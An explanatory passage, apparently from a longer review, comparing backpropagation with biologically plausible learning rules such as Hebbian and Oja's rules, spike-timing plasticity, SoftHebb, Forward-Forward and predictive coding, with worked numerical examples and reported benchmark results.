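Werfel and colleagues simulated a network of this size 100 times with each method, and the results matched their formulas. They also trained a network with a hidden layer and ten units per layer. At a low learning rate, all three methods did equally well. At ten times that rate, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at a hundred times that rate, node perturbation failed too.

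Perturbation and direct gradient descent perform equally at low learning rates because the random parts of many tiny changes cancel out. Perturbation is still slower, since direct gradient descent can use a higher rate.

The analysis is close to a worst case, in which every direction in the space of inputs matters equally. In many real problems fewer directions matter, and node perturbation can compete with the exact gradient even in a very large network if it has few outputs. Still, the human brain has some 100 trillion connections. If it perturbed them all at once, in the worst case it would need about 100 trillion trials to average out the noise, and an 80-year life lasts only 2.5 billion seconds. Perturbation might train some circuits, but if the brain learns well across many layers at once, it probably has a more informative signal than a single measure of success.

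### The early objections

Rumelhart and colleagues considered backpropagation, as they had described it, implausible as a model of learning in brains. They hoped their results would encourage a search for more realistic ways to follow a gradient.

Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared backpropagation with several other models, including his own adaptive resonance theory. According to Kolen and Pollack (1994), in *Backpropagation without weight transport*, his main objection was that backpropagation uses the same connections to compute both activity and errors, so information would have to flow both ways through a synapse.

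Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, brought the criticism to a wider audience in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). He considered most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* quotes his judgement that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation".

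In his 2020 article, Grossberg also objects that a network can suddenly lose old knowledge when it learns something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The problem is real, but he acknowledges that it can affect any method that adjusts shared weights using only the latest examples. The objection therefore applies to training on new data alone, whether or not the gradient comes from backpropagation.

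Backpropagation needs only a loss for the whole network, not a target for each neuron, and the data can supply the target used to compute that loss. When a network predicts the next word in a text, for example, the target is the word that comes next. This answers another common objection, that nobody supplies the brain with correct answers. The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that the brain has no teacher to set each neuron's proper activity.

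The harder objections concern how the error gets back to the connections that caused it.

### Matching backward connections

Computing the gradient for $w_1$ in the two-weight example required multiplying the output's error by $w_2$. In general, backpropagation must send errors back through connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, a requirement known as the weight transport problem.

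A digital computer meets it easily, because the chip can read a weight from memory once to compute activity and again to compute errors.

A chemical synapse works in one direction, because one cell releases the neurotransmitter and the other has the receptors. An error would have to return through different synapses, perhaps on different neurons. The strengths of those synapses would have to keep matching the forward ones as they changed. Daniel Yamins, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that it is reasonable to assume a neuron has access to its own synaptic weights, but not to another neuron's.

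A poor match can ruin learning. If the backward connection in the example had a strength of 1 instead of 2, the computed gradient for $w_1$ would be 1, half the correct value, but the change would still reduce the loss. If the strength were −2, the gradient would be −2 and each change to $w_1$ would increase the loss. In a large network, mismatches also mix up the errors of different units. However, learning may not need a perfect match, and several later rules tolerate an imperfect one.

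Neurons with one-way synapses would have this problem even if they sent precise numbers instead of spikes, in sync with a shared clock.

### Slopes and spikes

Backpropagation multiplies each error by the slope $f'$, which measures how much a unit's output changes per small change in its total input. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that almost any function would work if its slope was bounded. Engineers can choose a function with a convenient slope, and software calculates the slope automatically. The common function that replaces negative totals with zero has a slope of 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones. The slope is undefined at zero, so software picks a value there.

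A spike is all-or-nothing, so backpropagation can't use its slope. If a unit outputs 1 when its total input reaches 1 and 0 otherwise, raising a weight so that the total goes from 0.7 to 0.75 still produces no spike, and the loss doesn't change. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the error by this slope before passing it back, so the error becomes zero and no earlier weight would ever change.

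Firing rates can avoid this problem because they vary more smoothly than single spikes. In the earlier example of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, raising the steady input from 21 to 30 millivolts raised the rate from 33 to 90 spikes a second, an average slope of about 6 spikes a second per millivolt. But the slope differs from neuron to neuron and changes with the input, and Ororbia points out that a backward pathway would need precise information about it. Engineers who train artificial spiking networks usually replace the real slope with a smooth one.

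Errors are also hard to represent with spikes, because they can be negative and a firing rate can't. A neuron could signal a negative error by firing below its normal rate, but a cortical neuron that fires only a few times a second has little room to go lower. Separate neurons for positive and negative errors would avoid this problem but would require more cells and wiring.

The conflict with spikes is therefore serious for single pulses and milder for the average activity of many cells.

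### Order and memory without a clock

Three more of backpropagation's needs concern timing, and here the brain's lack of a clock matters more than its spikes.

#### Separate phases

The forward pass computes activity and the backward pass computes errors. A program on a clocked chip finishes the forward pass before it starts the backward pass and stores activity and errors separately, so an error never alters the activity that produced it.

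The brain has no clock to switch all its cells between two such phases, and it keeps receiving input while it learns. Feedback connections in the cortex also change the activity of the neurons they reach, whereas errors in backpropagation change only the weights. Werfel and colleagues add that each unit would have to distinguish the two kinds of signal and treat them very differently.

#### Stored activities

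The gradient for each weight depends on the activity that passed through it during the forward pass. The network therefore has to store every unit's output until the backward pass uses it. A computer keeps these outputs in ordinary memory.

Suppose a signal passes through ten stages of neurons, each taking 10 milliseconds, and the error returns at the same speed. The error reaches the first stage nearly 200 milliseconds after that stage was active. By then the original voltage has leaked away, and the neuron has probably responded to something else. If the input in the two-weight example had changed from 1 to −1 by the time the error arrived, the gradient for $w_1$ would be −2 instead of 2, and the update would push $w_1$ in the wrong direction. The plateau potentials described earlier last for many tens of milliseconds, long enough to help with short delays but not this one. A synapse would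 need some slower chemical record of its recent activity.

Backpropagation needs much more storage when a network contains loops. It can't run directly on units that feed back to one another, as most neurons in the cortex do, so engineers treat each time step as a separate layer. A network that runs for 1,000 steps becomes a network of 1,000 layers that all share the same weights. The computer stores every unit's output at every step, then works through the steps in reverse. To learn this way, a brain would need a detailed record of its recent activity and a way to replay it backward.

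#### Layers that wait

No layer can change its weights until the signal has reached the output and the error has come back through all the later layers. Ororbia calls this update locking. In the ten-stage example, the first stage would wait nearly a fifth of a second before it could learn from one input, while new inputs kept arriving.

On a single chip the wait is short. It is a bigger problem when engineers spread a large network over many chips, because some chips sit idle until others finish. Engineers reduce this idle time by sending several batches of examples through the network in turn. Ororbia expects that learning rules without this locking would let different parts of a network learn in parallel, each at its own pace. That is one reason engineers as well as neuroscientists look for such rules.

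Backpropagation needs each step to happen in the right order and each error to be matched with the activity that caused it, but it doesn't need a clock. A clockless machine could do this if every layer began its backward step when errors arrived from the next layer, and if each error carried a label for the example it came from. Engineers can add such labels to digital messages, but a spike can't carry one, so a brain would have to match errors to activity by their timing or by the route they took.

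## Hebbian and other strictly local learning rules

A brain that learned by strictly local rules would not have to match returning errors to past activity, because no errors would be sent back. A strictly local rule changes each connection using only signals present at that connection or in its layer. The oldest such rule comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together.

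### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

Let a neuron's output be the weighted sum of its inputs, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Hebb's rule changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, x_i\, y,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Larger weights produce a larger output, and a larger output produces larger changes, so the weights run away. With a single input fixed at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 10% at each step. After 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times its original size.

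In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that makes the neuron forget in proportion to its weights:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, y\,(x_i - y\, w_i).$$

The rule is still local, because each synapse's update uses only its input, its own weight and the neuron's output $y$. If $L$ is the length of the weight vector, with $L^2 = \sum_i w_i^2$, then for a small learning rate $\eta$ each step changes $L^2$ by about $2\eta y^2(1 - L^2)$, which moves $L$ toward 1.

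Suppose a neuron with two inputs receives the patterns (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) equally often, where a negative number means activity below average. The inputs tend to rise and fall together, so the variance along the diagonal where they are equal is 4.5, nine times the variance of 0.5 perpendicular to it. The table starts from weights of (1, 0) and uses a learning rate of 0.1, with each update averaged over the four patterns.

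| Updates | Weights under Hebb's rule | Weights under Oja's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.25, 0.20) | (1.00, 0.20) |
| 2 | (1.60, 0.50) | (0.95, 0.38) |
| 10 | (21.4, 19.7) | (0.71, 0.70) |
| 20 | (845, 843) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Both rules turn the weights toward the diagonal, the direction of greatest variation, which statisticians call the first principal component. Only Oja's rule keeps the weights at a usable size.

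In a layer of such neurons, every neuron would learn the same direction. Modellers prevent this by making the neurons compete, so that the most active ones suppress the others and each specialises in different patterns.

### Spike timing and reward

Hebb's rule as written ignores which neuron fired first. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity takes the order into account. If the two spikes are a time $s$ apart, the weight rises when the input spike came first and falls when the output spike did:

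$$\Delta w_{\text{input first}} = A_+ e^{-s/\tau_+}, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{output first}} = -A_- e^{-s/\tau_-}.$$

The constants $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the size of the change, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how quickly it fades as the spikes get further apart. With $A_+ = 0.01$ and $\tau_+ = 20$ milliseconds, an input spike 10 milliseconds before the output spike raises the weight by 0.006, and one 40 milliseconds before raises it by 0.001. An input that arrives just after the output spike cannot have helped to cause it, so the synapse weakens.

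Three-factor rules multiply a Hebbian change by a signal $m$ that many synapses receive at once:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, m\, x_i\, y.$$

The signal $m$ might be the reward an animal has just received minus the reward it expected. If $m$ is zero, the synapse does not change, and if $m$ is negative, the synapse weakens.

Biologists have observed both kinds of plasticity in real synapses. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) cites abundant evidence for Hebbian plasticity that depends on spikes, and for the inhibition between cortical neurons that makes them compete. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which dopamine determined whether Hebbian plasticity occurred, and others in which it changed synaptic weakening into strengthening. These experiments support the general form of three-factor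 rules but do not establish the exact formula. Oja's rule is a mathematical idealisation, although neurons have slower ways of scaling back their synapses when they fire too much.

### What is common and what is useful

A local rule can find what is frequent in a neuron's input, but the task may depend on something else. Suppose the network in the numerical example has to decide whether the first input is larger than the second. The answer is yes for (2, 1) and no for (1, 2). The neuron trained with Oja's rule outputs 2.1 for both pairs, because it has learned the direction in which they agree, and no later layer can recover the difference from that output. Backpropagation would send back an error that pushed the weights toward opposite signs, such as (1, −1), which make the output positive only when the first input is larger.

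A reward signal indicates whether the network did well, but not which connections were responsible. If a network gives the right answer even though one of its active neurons pushed toward the wrong answer, the reward strengthens that neuron's active inputs along with all the others. Such mistakes can average out over many trials, but as with random perturbation, a larger network needs more trials.

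Lv, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Localized Learning*, compared several learning rules using the same convolutional network, a design that applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The network classified 29.9% of the test images correctly with Hebbian learning, 33.2% with a reward-modulated version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and 75.1% with backpropagation.

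Adding layers often lowers accuracy. Journé and colleagues found that a fully connected Hebbian network scored 43.9% on CIFAR-10 with one hidden layer and 32.9% with two. Singh (2026), in *EMA Is Not All You Need*, tried four local rules on the forward connections of a language network. Each either collapsed, with all neurons representing the same thing, or did no better than random weights.

### SoftHebb

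SoftHebb, the method that Journé and colleagues proposed in 2022, gets further by making the competition gradual. If $u_k$ is the total weighted input to neuron $k$, its output is its share of the layer's activity,

$$y_k = \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{u_l/\tau}},$$

where a lower $\tau$ makes the competition harsher. The weights then follow a relative of Oja's rule:

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik}).$$

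The most active neuron makes this change, and all the others make the opposite change, which pushes them away from a pattern that another neuron already represents.

Journé and colleagues trained each convolutional layer and froze it before starting the next. They showed the network every training image once, without labels. They then used labels to train a single layer to classify the images from the resulting features. This network scored 80.3% on CIFAR-10, and the same network trained entirely by backpropagation scored 84.0%.

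The comparison favors SoftHebb more than it appears to, because even untrained features do well on this test. With one convolutional layer, random weights gave 63.9%, SoftHebb 71.1% and backpropagation 72.4%. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, SoftHebb reached 27.3% and random weights 14.0%. Journé and colleagues lacked the resources to run backpropagation on ImageNet, but Hua and colleagues later used it to train a SoftHebb network and got 58.84%, compared with 26.08% using SoftHebb's own learning rule.

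SoftHebb also depends on an unusual design in which each layer has four times as many neurons as the one before. Hua and colleagues found that adding layers did not help SoftHebb in several other designs. They came much closer to matching backpropagation, but only by using it to set the direction of each weight change.

Progress since then has been modest. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) assigns every neuron in each learned layer to a class. Each example strengthens the correct class and weakens the wrong class with the highest score. The method trains all the layers together without calculating gradients and reaches 80.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as SoftHebb four years earlier. It also uses labels more than SoftHebb does, since every layer is told which wrong class scored highest.

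### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who popularised backpropagation, proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data. In the simplest version for labelled images, the network receives an image with its correct label written into it, then an image with a wrong label. Each layer learns to have high activity for the correct pair and low activity for the wrong one.

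A layer's "goodness" is the sum of its squared activities. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a layer assigns to its input being true as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g - \theta)}}, \qquad g = \sum_j y_j^2,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. If two neurons have activities of 1 and 2, then $g$ is 5, and with a threshold of 3 the layer is 88% confident that the pair is true.

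The layer adjusts its weights to make this probability more accurate. For units that replace negative totals with zero, the adjustment is

$$\Delta w_{ji} = \begin{cases} 2\eta\,(1-p)\,x_i\,y_j & \text{for true data},\\ -2\eta\,p\,x_i\,y_j & \text{for false data}.\end{cases}$$

This is Hebb's rule with a changing sign and size. In the example, the layer would change its weights only a little if the pair was true, and about seven times as much in the opposite direction if it was false. To classify a new image, the network tries every possible label and picks the one with the highest goodness.

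*From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (Smith, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more brain-like version based on this connection. It reverses the goal, so that false pairs raise activity and true pairs lower it, and is equivalent to a three-factor Hebbian rule under certain conditions. The third factor is a single signal, sent to the whole network, that indicates whether the pair is true. A five-layer network trained this way classified 95% of handwritten digits correctly, and its activity resembled that of the visual cortex, which suppresses expected input and responds more strongly to surprises. Classifying digits is an easy test, so the model is better evidence about how the cortex might signal surprise than about how it learns difficult tasks.

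#### Results on ImageNet

Hinton's original Forward-Forward algorithm reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, raised this to 90.62% and were the first to report Forward-Forward results on ImageNet. Their method needs no false data and measures goodness separately in different patches of the image. Fixed random weights convert these measurements into a score for each class, and every layer compares its scores with the true label.

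An 11-layer network trained this way got 26.21% of ImageNet images right on its first guess. Hua and colleagues report 75.99% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, trained by backpropagation. But the two networks differ in much more than their learning rule, since ResNet-50 is far deeper and has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. When Gong and colleagues trained the same 8-layer network by both methods, their method scored 23.04% and backpropagation 46.16%, a gap of 23 points instead of 50.

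The local method also did better with a different design, an 18-layer ResNet four times the usual width, with which Gong and colleagues reached 51.58%. Hua and colleagues report 69.57% for backpropagation on the same type of network at its usual width.

The gap is smaller on easier tests. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, compared a strong Forward-Forward variant with backpropagation using the same network and training recipe. Backpropagation scored 2.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points higher on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On artificial data, Forward-Forward overtook backpropagation as the number of classes grew, so success on such data is a poor guide to performance on real images.

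Chen's variant reached only 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports that local learning reached 71.6% on the same classes with a deeper network and a measure of how different groups of neurons vary together.

#### The cost of locality

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, tested locality more directly by dividing a 12-layer network into blocks and letting gradients flow within each block but not between them. The table gives the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

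| How far gradients can travel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 layer (strictly local) | 53.0% |
| 2 layers | 58.1% |
| 3 layers | 67.6% |
| 4 layers | 72.2% |
| 6 layers | 76.2% |
| All 12 layers, using goodness | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation, using the task's own loss | 85.7% |

Since the basic network stayed the same, this is good evidence that blocking the error hurts performance. The last 7 points come from training on goodness instead of the task itself. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the rest: each layer learns from inputs that keep changing as the layers below it learn, and deeper layers tend to represent different images in increasingly similar ways. Their proofs of these effects rely on simplifying assumptions.

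They also trained language models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. With 124 million weights, backpropagation reached a perplexity of 28 and Forward-Forward reached 258. A local method that gave each layer its own word-prediction task reached 42. The relative gap between backpropagation and both local methods grew with model size. For the better local method, perplexity rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times that of backpropagation.

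### A dendritic rule that sends errors back

Lv and colleagues developed a rule that seems to be an exception to this pattern. It scored 70.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.9% for simple Hebbian learning in the same test. Their model neuron has separate compartments for its two kinds of input. Dendrites near the base of the cell receive activity from the layer below, dendrites at the top receive an expected value from the layer above, and the cell body computes the difference. Lv and colleagues call this difference a local error because each cell computes its own.

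But the information in that error comes from the output. Their algorithm first runs the network forward, then calculates the error $\xi_i$ of each layer from the error of the layer above it:

$$\xi_i = \Theta_i^{T}\,\big[\,\xi_{i+1} \odot f'(W_i u_i)\,\big].$$

Here $u_i$ is the layer's activity, $W_i$ holds the forward weights, $\Theta_i$ holds separate backward weights that the network learns, $f'$ is the slope of the units' activation function, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Backpropagation uses the same equation with $W_i$ in place of $\Theta_i$. The rule therefore does not need backward weights that match the forward ones, but it does send an error back through every layer. Because it relies on this error feedback, its success is little evidence of what strictly local learning can do.

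Forward-Forward's accuracy also depends heavily on the implementation. In the same benchmark, it scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, no better than guessing, whereas the best variants designed for such networks exceed 90%.

### Where local rules do well

Local rules are most useful when labels are scarce, because they can learn from unlabelled data. On STL-10, an image collection with few labels, SoftHebb scored 76.2%, while the same network trained on the labels by backpropagation scored 74.5%. But backpropagation can also train a network without labels, for example by teaching it to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same. Journé and colleagues list a score of 91.5% for a larger network trained this way.

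Local rules can also work well when the most common patterns are the useful ones. Singh built a network that learned some of its feedback connections by a Hebbian rule and kept running averages of its recent activity. Its task was to identify the grammatical role of each word in sentences from an artificial language of 147 words. Singh used labels only to train a simple readout, and the network reached 96% of the accuracy of a fully supervised model. When the sentences contained new content words, it was better than the supervised model at recognising roles that depend on word order, such as the verb in a relative clause (89% against 8%), but much worse with nouns. Most of the benefit came from the running averages in the lowest level, and higher levels did worse.

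In shallow networks, local rules can perform almost as well as backpropagation. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) describes a local rule that fell 0.27% short of backpropagation when both used an output layer trained by backpropagation. The local rule also withstood adversarial attacks better, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a network fail.

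Layers with local rules learn in parallel and exchange less data. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) suggests that exchanging less data may save energy on hardware where communication is the bottleneck. Layers that learn on their own also don't need to store their activity for a backward pass. Gong and colleagues calculated that their method could cut this storage from 150 megabytes to 1.25 megabytes.

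The memory saving can disappear on ordinary hardware. Chen found that Forward-Forward used 7.90 gigabytes of memory in total on an 8-gigabyte graphics card and processed 138 images a second. Backpropagation used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second by handling each batch in smaller pieces and adding up their gradients.

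## Predictive coding as a learning rule

Like the dendritic rule that Lv and colleagues tested, predictive coding sends errors back through the network, but without a separate backward pass. Each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the prediction errors spread through the network until they balance. Each connection then changes using only nearby signals, including the error next to it. Predictive coding is still an error-feedback rule, because early layers learn from an error that started at the output.

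### From compression to vision

Predictive coding comes from signal compression. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels, 2025) traces it to work by P. Elias in the 1950s. If a receiver can predict most of a signal, the sender only needs to transmit the errors in the prediction.

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that higher areas of the visual cortex send predictions down to lower areas, and that lower areas send up only the errors. In their model, the higher areas then adjust their activity to make their predictions fit the image better.

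The model offered an explanation for end-stopping, in which a neuron responds strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the region it monitors. In the model, these neurons signal prediction errors. Long edges are common in natural images, so the higher area predicts a long bar well and little error remains. A short bar is harder to predict, so it leaves a larger error and the neuron responds more strongly.

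Rao and Ballard's model learned from images without labels. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, adapted it to learn from targets. They reversed the hierarchy, putting the input at the level that makes predictions and the target at the level that receives them. In their example, a child learns the sounds of letters. Activity representing a letter's shape predicts activity in the auditory cortex, and a parent saying the sound provides the target.

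Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023), in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, note that networks which keep the original direction have been poor classifiers, consistently failing to exceed 80% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The version that learns well from labels therefore differs from the one that explained end-stopping.

### Settling before learning

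In an ordinary network, a unit's activity is whatever the layer before it dictates. In predictive coding that value is only a prediction, and the activity can differ from it. For unit $j$ in layer $\ell$, the prediction $\mu$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are

$$\mu_j^{\ell} = f(z_j^{\ell}), \qquad z_j^{\ell} = \sum_i w_{ji}^{\ell}\, a_i^{\ell-1}, \qquad \varepsilon_j^{\ell} = a_j^{\ell} - \mu_j^{\ell},$$

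where the other symbols have the same meanings as in backpropagation. The network learns from one example as follows.

1. It runs forward from the input, which gives every hidden unit a starting activity equal to its prediction.
2. The training program clamps the output units, which means that it holds them at the target. The input units stay clamped too. The only error is now at the output.
3. The hidden activities change in small steps that reduce the summed squared error, $F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum \varepsilon^2$, until it stops falling.
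4. Each weight changes once, in the direction that reduces $F$ further.

The changes in steps 3 and 4 are

$$\Delta a_i^{\ell} = \gamma\Big(-\varepsilon_i^{\ell} + \sum_j w_{ji}^{\ell+1} f'(z_j^{\ell+1})\,\varepsilon_j^{\ell+1}\Big), \qquad \Delta w_{ji}^{\ell} = \eta\,\varepsilon_j^{\ell}\, f'(z_j^{\ell})\, a_i^{\ell-1}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size for activities and $\eta$ is the learning rate for weights. The first term in $\Delta a$ pulls a unit toward the value the previous layer predicts, and the second pulls it toward a value that would better predict the next layer. The weight change resembles Hebb's rule because it multiplies the activity at one end of the connection by the error at the other.

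The two-weight network from the backpropagation example had $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 2$ and a target of 0, with units that output their totals unchanged. If $h$ is the activity of the hidden unit,

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - w_1 x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - w_2 h)^2.$$

The hidden unit starts at 0.5 and predicts an output of 1. With a step size of 0.1, it settles like this:

| Steps | Hidden activity | Hidden error | Output error | $F$ |
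|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.3 | 0.106 |
| Settled | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The two pulls balance at 0.1, where the hidden error equals the output error times $w_2$. The change to $w_1$ is then proportional to $-0.4 \times 1 = -0.4$, and the change to $w_2$ to $-0.2 \times 0.1 = -0.02$. Backpropagation gives −2 for $w_1$ and −0.5 for $w_2$. Both methods lower both weights, but predictive coding changes $w_1$ 20 times as much as $w_2$, while backpropagation changes it only four times as much.

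Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, explains the difference by showing that predictive coding reduces a rescaled version of the ordinary loss. In this example the settled value of $F$ is

$$F^* = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 w_1 x - t)^2}{1 + w_2^2} = \frac{0.5}{5} = 0.1.$$

Lowering $w_2$ shrinks the numerator, but it also shrinks the denominator, which cancels most of the benefit. That is why $w_2$ hardly changes.

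Predictive coding still needs matching connections, since $w_2$ both carries the prediction forward and scales the error on its way back. Zahid and colleagues consider this less of a problem than in backpropagation because the forward and backward synapses join the same two cells, so a Hebbian rule could change both by the same amount. The two synapses would still have to start out equal or lose their initial difference over time. Zahid and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned the two sets of connections separately with little loss of accuracy.

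### What "equals backpropagation" means

Several papers show that predictive coding can produce the same weight changes as backpropagation, but only under conditions that the example above does not meet.

Once the network has settled, each layer's error depends on the next layer's error exactly as in backpropagation. But backpropagation uses the activities from the forward pass, and settling changes them. The two methods therefore agree only if this change is small, and Whittington and Bogacz identified two cases where it is.

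The first is a network whose output is already close to the target. If the target in the example were 0.9 instead of 0, predictive coding would give changes of −0.04 and −0.0092, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. Backpropagation would give −0.2 and −0.05, a ratio of 4 to 1. The directions nearly match, and a higher learning rate can make up for predictive coding's smaller changes.

The second is a network in which the output error has very little influence during settling. If the program divides that error by 100, the hidden unit settles at 0.48, close to where it began. Multiplying the learning rate by 100 to compensate gives changes of −1.92 and −0.46. Whittington and Bogacz trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, with and without this adjustment. Both versions reached validation errors of 1.7% to 1.8%, as did backpropagation, so an exact match was unnecessary for this easy task.

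Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended the result to any network that backpropagation can train, including convolutional and recurrent ones. Their method holds the predictions fixed at their initial values while the activities settle. In the example, the output error stays at −1, and the hidden error settles at $2 \times (-1) = -2$. The weight changes, calculated with the original hidden activity of 0.5, are −2 and −0.5, the same as in backpropagation.

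Timing the weight changes correctly achieves the same thing without fixing the predictions. In *Reverse Differentiation via Predictive Coding*, Salvatori, Song and colleagues use a step size of 1 and change each layer's weights when the error first reaches that layer. In the example, $w_2$ changes immediately, by −0.5. The hidden unit then moves to −1.5, which makes its error −2, and $w_1$ changes by −2. If $w_1$ changed one step later, the hidden unit would already have moved to 6.5 and its error would be 6, so $w_1$ would change in the wrong direction.

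The original form of this method failed on transformers (the design behind language models) and on residual networks. Both have shortcuts that skip layers, so errors reach the same layer at different times. Salvatori and colleagues solved this by lengthening the shorter routes with units that only pass the signal on, until every route had the same length.

Rosenbaum (2022), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, questions what these results achieve. With fixed predictions and a step size of 1, each layer's error changes only once, from zero to its backpropagation value, and the layers change in the same order as in backpropagation. Rosenbaum describes this as "just backpropagation with extra steps" and doubts that it is any more plausible as a model of the brain.

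Fixing the predictions also abandons the original purpose of settling, which was to find activities that fit both the input and the target. In the example, settling with fixed predictions moves the hidden unit to −1.5. The errors there are −2 and 3 when measured against up-to-date predictions, so $F$ rises from 0.5 to 6.5. Zahid and colleagues show that, in general, neither the fixed-prediction method nor the timed one follows the gradient of $F$. The "errors" in the fixed-prediction version measure how much each unit affects the loss, and Rosenbaum found that they do not necessarily mark the surprising parts of an image.

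The plain predictive coding algorithm serves the same purpose but is less reliable. In Rosenbaum's tests, a five-layer network on MNIST learned about as well as with backpropagation, even though its weight changes did not match the gradient. On a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, the loss kept growing.

The exact versions of predictive coding carry out backpropagation using signals between neighbouring layers, while the plain version is a different learning rule. Evidence that one works therefore doesn't necessarily show that the other does.

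### The cost of settling

Each settling step recomputes the predictions and passes the errors back, which takes about two multiplications per weight, compared with three for a complete backpropagation update. Rosenbaum notes that earlier work used 100 to 200 steps per update, which would take about 70 to 130 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation.

Rosenbaum's own timings imply a similar slowdown. With fixed predictions and only 20 steps, training on CIFAR-10 took 848 seconds, compared with 58 for backpropagation. If each step took the same time, 100 steps would take about 70 times as long as backpropagation and 200 steps about 140 times, so the slowdown of roughly 100-fold depends on how many steps the network is given to settle. With a step size of 1 and only as many steps as layers, Rosenbaum cut the time to 300 seconds, still five times as long as backpropagation.

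Zahid and colleagues prove that the backpropagation-equivalent versions can't run faster than backpropagation, even on parallel hardware that updates all layers at once. An error crosses only one layer per step, so a network with $L$ layers needs at least about $L$ steps, and each step takes as long as the slowest layer's update. In their experiments, the weight changes quickly stopped resembling backpropagation's when the number of steps fell below the number of layers.

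The proof does not cover versions that give up the match. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) describes a chip design in which each neuron has its own core that stores its weights. The chip uses incremental predictive coding, which changes the weights at every settling step instead of after settling ends, so it needs no controller to switch between settling and learning. For layers of $n$ units, each step takes a number of clock cycles proportional to $n$, compared with $n^2$ for a machine that handles one connection at a time.

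That comparison favours the new chip too much, because the graphics chips that run backpropagation already handle thousands of connections at once. Oh also tested learning only in software, on five small regression problems, and measured the error on the training points. The design shows that the circuit is possible, but not that it would beat a modern chip.

Oh suggests that analog circuits could do the same work with smaller neurons. In such a circuit, or in a brain, the neurons would settle continuously, and separate steps would exist only in simulations. If a unit's time constant is 10 milliseconds, a step of size 0.1 represents 1 millisecond, and 200 steps represent a fifth of a second. The extra arithmetic is therefore a problem for digital computers, while the difficulty for a brain would be that its input and target have to stay constant as its neurons settle.

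### Why depth is hard

After the first settling step in the example, the hidden error was −0.2, which is the step size of 0.1 times backpropagation's error of −2. In a deeper network, each further layer back would multiply the first signal by another 0.1. If every weight is 1 and the output error is 1, the first signal to reach a layer ten steps back is $0.1^{10}$, or a ten-billionth. In general, crossing $k$ layers multiplies the first signal by $\gamma^k$ and by the weights and slopes along the way.

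Further settling strengthens the signal, but deep networks settle very slowly. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, ran an untrained 64-layer network for 10,000 steps of size 0.05. The error was 0.28 in layer 63, next to the output, but 0.004 in layer 60, less than a millionth in layer 50 and below $10^{-17}$ in layer 10. Weight changes are proportional to these errors, so most of the network would not learn.

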